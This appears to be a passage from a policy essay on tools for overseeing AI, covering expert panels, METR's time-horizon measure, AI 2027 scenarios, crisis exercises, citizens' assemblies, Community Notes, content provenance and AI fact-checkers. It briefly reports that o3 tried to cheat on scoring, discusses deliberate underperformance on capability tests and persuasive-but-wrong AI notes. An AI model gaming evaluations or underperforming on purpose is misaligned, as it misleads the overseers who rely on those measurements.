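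The need for agreement can also make a panel too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because it found too little published research to estimate it. A minister who didn't read the footnotes could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Ressa described the UN report as the floor of the panel's concern, which suggests a similar tendency.

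A panel can avoid hiding disagreement among its members by publishing the range of their views alongside what they agree on. The International AI Safety Report partly does this by including expert forecasts and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

The slowness of these reports is harder to fix. The February report covered evidence published before December 2025 and put the length of programming tasks that AI agents could do reliably at about half an hour. Before midsummer, METR had measured 3.1 hours at 80% reliability. It helps to publish short updates between annual reports, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) did as part of *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and to explain how a conclusion would change if the trend continued.

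### Telling the public what scientists agree on

Panels might also influence public opinion. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment with 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

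The 97% message moved people's estimates of scientific agreement closer to the truth by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by only 0.06 to 0.10. Worry rose by about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero, and support for public action did not directly increase. Also telling people that scientists saw climate change as a crisis made no further difference.

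The messages worked better on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, largely because these people had underestimated more how much climate scientists agreed. This is encouraging because Cook and Lewandowsky had found that a similar message made American conservatives more doubtful. But the participants were not representative of their countries, and the experiment measured only their immediate reactions.

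Nothing close to 97% of AI experts agree on the chance of catastrophe, so a panel can't honestly report that kind of consensus to the public. It could report agreement on narrower points, such as the UN panel's finding that no known method guarantees that AI systems will follow instructions. The climate experiment suggests that people would learn what experts think, but that their support for new laws wouldn't grow much. This small effect on support may matter less for AI than for climate, because most people in the surveys already favour regulating AI.

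### One number for AI progress

Officials can follow a trend more easily than a 200-page report, but for years AI had no good trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon got nearly everything right on each new test, and researchers replaced it with a harder one whose scores were not comparable. METR proposed a common scale, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

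METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, had each model attempt the same ones, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the model's time horizon. β is how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%.

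Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 23% chance on a 40-hour task. Its horizon is therefore 10 hours at 50% reliability but two hours at 80%. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, and an official deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should want a higher one.

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, an estimate that *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed after METR's researchers added longer tasks. METR's chart spread far beyond specialists, probably because it expresses progress in hours instead of test scores and shows a simple trend. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, investors studied the chart and AI companies competed for higher scores. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls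 it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. People who disagree about AI's future now often argue about the same chart, so it serves as a kind of shared mental model.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

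The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that software can score all of them, few carry a penalty for mistakes, and none requires working with other agents. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. These faults matter more for claims about replacing workers than for comparing this year's models with last year's.

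### When tasks become hard to measure

METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models could do nearly all the tasks in the expanded set. Because the models failed so few tasks, the estimates became very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) describes a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR published harder tasks and new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

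Models did less well on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level.

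Measuring progress is becoming harder for two reasons. To time a 27-hour task, METR has to pay a skilled person, and ideally several, for more than three working days. And when a task has no checkable answer, experts have to judge each attempt, so the score depends partly on the experts. The tasks that would best show whether AI can direct its own research are among the hardest to score.

Measures also tend to become targets. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A developer that wants a high time horizon can train its models on similar tasks, which can raise the measurement more than it improves the models' other work. Models can also exploit the scoring. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks.

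Investors now reward developers when their models look better on the test. If a law required a licence for models with horizons above 40 hours, developers would have reason to make their models look worse. A regulator that used the horizon this way would need secret tasks and a way to detect deliberate failure.

It would also need other measures with different weaknesses. One is METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people can. In a contest to train a small language model faster, six models had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. These figures are rough because the human costs came from interviews with two people and an AI model's estimates.

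### Two pictures of the future

Measurements show how fast AI is improving, but officials also need some idea of what that progress might lead to. The two best-known accounts of this appeared in April 2025.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others, describes a scenario almost month by month. A fictional American company automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the company races China and its AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control of its AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said a month after it was published that he had read it.

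Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if models improve quickly, people will need decades to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They expect humans to keep control mostly by ordinary means, such as audits and limits on what AI systems may do. They favour making society more resilient over restricting who can develop AI.

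In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and more government capacity to follow the industry. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

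A year later both camps had changed their views, but not in the same way. On 10 November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

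On the same day, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani published *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*. They expected rapid improvement to continue and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, but did not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They thought changes in people and organisations would still determine how quickly AI had effects. They also saw a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

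New evidence has not settled the argument, partly because each side can point to a different measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's work to argue that AI is falling further behind that scenario. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz compares how fast models improve, while Naam compares the length of real tasks they complete.

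Vivid stories can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

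*AI 2027* is open to the same mistake. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers who remember the story may prepare for a race between one American and one Chinese company and neglect other dangers. But people can check the assumptions in a detailed scenario, which they can't do with a vague warning.

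The best protection is to use several scenarios that can't all be true. In "robust decision making", analysts test a policy against hundreds of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Incident reporting, for example, is useful in both of the April 2025 scenarios, while a ban on training larger models would be far more valuable in one than in the other.

### Rehearsing a crisis

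In a tabletop exercise, people act out their responses to an invented crisis, usually in a single day. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI, players run governments and companies that compete to develop powerful systems. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reported that, across 43 games, players often raced one another and found it hard to cooperate. This shows how people behave under rules that the same researchers wrote, so it is only weak evidence about real governments.

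Exercises can produce practical guidance. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to rehearse an AI security incident. In January 2025 it drew on its exercises to publish a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. Nobody has yet shown that people who took part handle real AI incidents better.

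Research on other teams suggests that the discussion afterwards is important. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who held a debrief performed about 25% better than those who didn't. A government also has to fix the faults it finds. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found its plans inadequate for a severe one. By June 2020 officials had completed fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

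### Plans agreed in advance

Companies and governments could also tell each other beforehand what they would do. Twelve AI companies have published safety policies with "if-then" commitments to take specified precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that people can accept such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger is close. But Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that these commitments focus on prevention and hardly cover how organisations would respond together if prevention failed.

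Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. To discourage empty promises, organisations might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

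The Medicare breach shows how this could help. OpenAI might have filed a plan to email the affected agency about any intrusion, and Services Australia a plan to read its security inbox once a day. Each plan would have looked adequate on its own. Someone comparing them would have seen that an urgent warning could sit unread for a day or more, and could have asked both organisations for a telephone number.

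The idea draws on established systems. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the UN's nuclear agency has a standard scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to argue over terms in an emergency. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players understood the stakes but didn't know how much money was needed.

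The bonds may be the weakest part of the proposal. If a company will lose money by failing to act when a trigger is met, it has reason to choose a trigger that is vague or hard to reach. Someone would also have to decide, perhaps during the crisis, whether the trigger had been met. Detailed plans could also help attackers, so Mengesha would let the registry restrict access to them. Filing plans would be useful without bonds, even if it only made the organisations find out whom to call.

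In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) plan for the period after a disaster, when governments may briefly accept rules they had resisted. They want diplomats to draft agreements now, in modules that governments can combine to suit the crisis. Their precedent is American officials' plan to cut the use of certain refrigerant gases, drafted years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. They also propose private channels between governments, emergency powers with defined triggers and court supervision, and a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes.

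Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises and conclude that AI crises with disputed causes are among the least likely to produce lasting rules. After the 2008 financial crash, governments broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, all the major powers had suffered, and institutions with the necessary expertise already existed. During COVID-19, governments disputed the origin of the virus, experts became politically divisive, and countries blamed one another. The conclusion is plausible, but three cases chosen after their outcomes were known can't prove it.

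They therefore suggest that allied governments prepare to investigate AI incidents together and announce the cause jointly. A joint announcement would be more credible than one country's, but a mistaken one would also mislead more people. The investigators would need access to the developer's logs within hours. Even then, a rival government may reject whatever they find. If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American network, or the reverse, findings from only one side's investigators would probably not settle who was responsible.

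## Public deliberation, fact-checking and news

Investigators and scientists can establish the facts about an AI incident, but the public may not believe them or ever hear of their work. Some proposals therefore involve the public directly, by asking a small group of citizens to study AI and advise officials. Others try to improve the information that reaches the public by correcting misleading posts, recording where photographs came from, paying for local reporting or building AI tools that check claims.

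### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose residents by lottery, give them several days to learn about a question, and ask them to agree on recommendations. They usually invite thousands of households at random, then select from those who accept so that the group matches the population in traits such as age and sex. People who accept may still care more about the subject than people who don't accept.

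Assemblies can influence big decisions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. A year later, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Deliberation can also bring opponents closer together. In a 2019 experiment, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of discussion. The participants' views on policy became much less polarised than those of a control group.

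Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in the spring of 2026 on how the county government should use AI. The council had approved the idea 3 to 1, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents, each paid $500, met over three weekends. They questioned experts, reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a heart-attack patient calling an unhelpful automated emergency line.

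The assembly passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% of the vote. They include telling residents when staff use AI to answer an email, leaving final decisions to humans, and creating an oversight board to classify AI systems by risk and audit them. One proposal that failed, with 79%, said the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments. If all 29 people voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24. (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the number of participants at 40, roughly what the county had planned, but no count of 40 votes comes to 79%.)

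With so few participants, luck affects the result. Suppose 85% of the county's residents would support a proposal if they all spent the same three weekends on it. A random group of 29 would still reject it about one time in four, and would pass a proposal with 70% support about one time in eleven. A second assembly on the same question would show how much the list depends on who took part, but few governments would pay for one.

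Authorities may also ignore an assembly. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on 150 French citizens' climate proposals "unfiltered", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the citizens rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Snohomish, councillors told KNKX they would consider turning the recommendations into law. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition in July. That recognition did not make the recommendations law, and New America's description of a November event about the assembly mentions no resulting law.

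A government can also use consultation to make earlier decisions look democratic. When the Snohomish participants saw the list of tools, one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI. Belgium held a panel of 60 citizens on AI between February and April 2024, but EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. An authority could guard against this by stating beforehand which decisions are still open and promising a written answer to every recommendation.

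The organisers' choices matter too. One Snohomish participant complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators reasonably wanted to focus on what the county directly controls, but this kept the group from discussing the AI issue many Americans feel most strongly about. County staff stayed away to protect the assembly's independence, so participants couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for.

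Taiwan is where public deliberation has come closest to changing a decision about AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry invited 200,000 people by text message to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with deepfakes of celebrities. About 450 of them, chosen to match the population, met online in small groups and strongly favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with a similar requirement. Scams were already a political problem, so the deliberation may have affected what the law required more than whether it passed.

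*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites Taiwan as evidence that public participation rebuilds trust. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and controlled Covid-19 unusually well in 2020, so the rise can't be credited to participation alone. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, concedes that many early consultations on AI were "nice to have" and easy to separate from the real decisions.

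Companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The public's input therefore changed a widely used AI system, but Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

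### Deliberation with help from AI

Assemblies are slow, and a facilitator can listen to only one conversation at a time. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of a language model as a mediator, which they called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain were placed in small groups, and each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft that did best across the predicted rankings. Members then criticised it, and the first model wrote a revised version.

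The research involved more than 5,700 people. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together, and results were similar in a sample that matched the British population. The margin over human mediators was small, but a model can serve thousands of groups at once. However, participants didn't talk to each other, and the system was built to find wording that people would endorse, whether or not it was accurate. On a factual question about AI, a group could agree on a false statement.

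Organisers have since used AI with much larger groups. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to sort and summarise the ideas. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. However, people chose whether to take part, and many of the ideas were about matters on which neighbours rarely disagree, such as local health care. Neither project dealt with rules on AI.

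### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging. If X published the notes with the most votes instead, a large political group could use them to attack its opponents.

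Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method when the company was still Twitter. A program predicts each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, by adding four terms:

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is a baseline, the same for every rating.
- i(u) is the rater's leniency.
- i(n) is the note's helpfulness.
- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

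The program infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, so X doesn't need to ask about their politics. It finds the helpfulness and viewpoint values that best fit all the ratings, which gives similar viewpoint values to people who rate notes alike. It penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can. In the original design, Twitter published a note if its helpfulness value was at least 0.40.

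Suppose 90 left-wing raters, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 right-wing raters, with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. The baseline is 0.3, nobody is especially lenient or strict, and the penalties are small enough to ignore. The left gives note B an average of 1.0 and the right gives it 0.1, so

0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 1.0
0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 0.1

The calculation gives a helpfulness of 0.25 and a viewpoint of 0.45. It gives note A, which both groups like, a much higher helpfulness.

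| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Viewpoint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Published? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average, and both notes would have passed Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The bridging method publishes only note A. X has since added other checks, but it still publishes its code and data, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out. They can't do this with most decisions by social media companies.

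### What the notes achieve

In Twitter's own randomised test, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. In a larger 2025 study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared about 40,000 posts with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without notes. Reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, which implies that roughly three quarters of the sharing had usually happened before the note arrived.

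Most Community Notes on X are never published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that X had published fewer than one in ten, and that publication took 14 days on average, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can greatly raise such an average. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found a publication rate of 10.85%. The rate for notes in Greek was 7.76%, mostly because few people had rated them. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, it was close to the overall rate.

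Notes limit the damage from single posts, but they don't seem to make the people who wrote those posts more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much misleading material people posted after receiving a note.

X published 21.7% of notes about AI and technology, twice the overall rate. This is limited evidence that notes could help with AI oversight, because Andreou and Sirivianos identified topics by keywords, and many of these notes may only point out that a picture is AI-generated. People who agree about that can still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. There is no well-documented case of a note changing a decision about AI.

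X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, though people still rate the notes. The programs can draft a note within minutes of a post, but it must then wait for enough raters from both sides. AI could also improve the notes' wording. In *Supernotes* (2025), Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine existing notes on a post into one, and participants preferred the result to the best existing note about 75% of the time. Haiwen Li and colleagues, who support AI-written notes, warned the same year that programs rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. Raters could also struggle to keep up with the number of notes.

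### Rehearsing an information crisis

Britain has looked at these problems as a matter of national security. In September 2025 Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, reports the results. The experts developed four invented crises:

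- Hostile states spread half-true stories about British banks until customers panic and withdraw their money.
- After a far-right chemical attack, deepfakes blame a minority community and set off revenge attacks.
- AI-generated evidence and corrupted digital records make it impossible for courts to hold people to account.
- A foreign technological power uses Britain's dependence on its digital services to cripple essential ones.

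The experts mapped how each crisis would unfold, including who would act and what they would believe, then added possible remedies to the maps to see where they might help. Seven areas for action came up in all four crises: local news, content provenance (records of where a picture or document came from), media literacy, cybersecurity, managing the risks of AI, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government preparedness.

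Each scenario borrows from real events. In 2019, for example, false WhatsApp rumours about Metro Bank led customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. Seger adds that similar workshops had anticipated communication failures during Covid-19. But people remember the scenarios that came true better than those that didn't, and a remedy that looks useful on a map may fail in practice. The exercise is a sensible way to choose which remedies to test, and most of the seven still need testing.

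In *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots*, Perry (2026) calls for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to enforce crisis protocols that platforms can now treat as voluntary. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, notes that no single institution is responsible for keeping reliable information visible in a crisis. A protocol for AI incidents could set out in advance which agency confirms the facts and how platforms direct people to that agency.

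### Local news

One argument for supporting local news comes from the studies of newspaper closures, which found that governments and companies behaved worse afterwards. Another is that people in a crisis will believe a reporter they know. Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026) calls on the next government to revitalise trusted news and local information. Perry considers Britain's innovation funding for local news an important first step but wants a longer-term strategy. The BBC already pays for about 165 reporters at local news organisations to cover councils and other public bodies.

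New funding won't necessarily undo the effects of a newsroom closure. Readers may not come back, and a newsroom that depends on public money may hesitate to criticise the government that provides it. Reporters also can't fill every gap in what the public knows. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, a false name for the attacker spread online and riots followed. Reporters could say the name was false, but the suspect was 17, and restrictions on naming minors kept them from publishing the real one until a judge allowed it.

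Snohomish County may be an example of local reporting that led to action on AI. In 2025 KNKX and Cascade PBS used public records to show that city employees in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. KNKX says the series partly prompted the assembly, and the councillor who sponsored the assembly called it the most interesting story he had read in years. But HeraldNet dates the council's vote to July 2025, and New America dates the reporting to August, after the vote. One date may be wrong, or the stories may have strengthened support for an existing plan. Either way, few national newspapers would have asked those cities for their records.

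### Content provenance

The leading provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group led by technology companies. A camera that uses it attaches a cryptographically signed record to each photograph, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. A reader's software can then check whether anyone has altered the picture without recording the change.

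*What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how this has worked in newsrooms. At one North American news organisation, the software that imported photographs deleted the records. After the supplier fixed it, the publishing system deleted them too. Many social networks also remove them. Another organisation declined to join because it thought its own name was a better guarantee. Photographers in dangerous places sometimes choose cameras without the standard because the data could help someone track them.

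Partial adoption makes the records less useful. Suppose 90% of the news photographs people see are genuine and no fake carries a valid record. If only 5% of genuine photographs have records, someone who sees a picture without one should still be about 90% confident that it is genuine. If 95% of them had records, that confidence should fall to about 31%. Readers could then spot many more fakes, but they would also doubt honest photographers who left the record out for good reasons.

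A valid record also can't show that a caption is true. A genuine photograph of a flood may show a different flood from the one in the caption, which is one reason Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* treats authentication and verification as separate tasks. The same cryptography may be more useful to AI oversight when applied to developers' logs. If a developer filed a digital fingerprint of its logs with a regulator every day, investigators could later tell whether anyone had changed them, but not whether the developer had recorded everything.

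### AI tools that check claims

Some researchers want AI to do more of the fact-checking. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches a tool that would let anyone looking at a claim immediately see where it came from and how well the evidence supports it. For example, an official who read that a model had passed a safety test could trace the claim to the original result, and might find that six reports all relied on a single blog post by a developer.

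Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, say such a tool should provide an audit trail that lists its evidence, the tools it used and how it judged its sources, and should state what would prove its conclusion wrong. This standard is demanding because the reasoning that current models display doesn't always match how they reached an answer. The researchers work at Google, which would benefit if people trusted AI for this purpose, but their standard would be hard for Google's products to meet.

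The experiments in which conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs suggest that AI can explain evidence well, but they dealt mostly with claims that experts had already examined. Claims about a new AI incident are harder to check because a tool can't trace evidence that a developer hasn't released. In the Medicare case, for example, even a perfect claim-checker would have found nothing for three months.

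If these tools work, people may come to depend on a few of them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls one version of this "trust lock-in", in which people adopt a tool because others trust it, and the tool then recommends itself and plays down its rivals. This could make a mediocre early product hard to replace. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) finds that AI systems are already becoming gatekeepers to news and often obscure its sources.

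Mistakes are also more likely to spread when people depend on one tool. Suppose three regulators each check a claim with a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. If they use different tools with unrelated errors, at least two regulators will be wrong about the same claim only 2.8% of the time. If they use the same tool, all three will be wrong 10% of the time. The rate for tools from different companies would probably fall in between, because developers train them on much of the same data.

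Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that organisations with less money concentrate on testing other people's tools. Testing is easiest where the answer eventually becomes known, as in forecasting, and hardest for conceptual questions, where people may favour an explanation because it is satisfying.

### When agreement hides a warning

Several of these methods reward agreement, but a correct warning may start with a few people whom most others don't believe. In 1990, a note saying that British beef might be dangerous would probably have divided people who trusted the agriculture ministry from people who didn't, and a bridging system might well have left the note unpublished.

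Andreou and Sirivianos found that Community Notes leaves many notes of this kind unpublished. The program predicted ratings better when they gave each rater and note two viewpoints instead of one. The first viewpoint seemed to be left versus right. They interpreted the second as trust in institutions because it mattered most for notes about Covid-19 and Ukraine, although they didn't measure raters' trust directly. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second viewpoint and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

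Some of those unpublished notes may have been bad. A system that published every note popular with people who distrust institutions would spread false claims about vaccines along with justified criticism of regulators. The researchers leave open what X should do. X would hide even more warnings if it required agreement across both divides, and would publish more mistaken notes if it required agreement across only one. The problem could be serious for AI, because a note that contradicts a regulator's reassurance about a model would probably divide people by how much they trust the regulator.

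Assemblies have more room for dissent. Some Snohomish participants wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators put these recommendations in an appendix. The final report also listed several dozen proposals that won more than half the vote but less than 80%. The Habermas Machine's most successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's. Even so, a single statement that everyone can accept may still soften a warning.

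Officials can use a minority warning without assuming it is true. A note that most raters reject is a poor choice to show under a post that millions will read, but a regulator could ask for a weekly list of the AI notes that divided people most sharply over trust in institutions, and have someone check the evidence behind a few of them.
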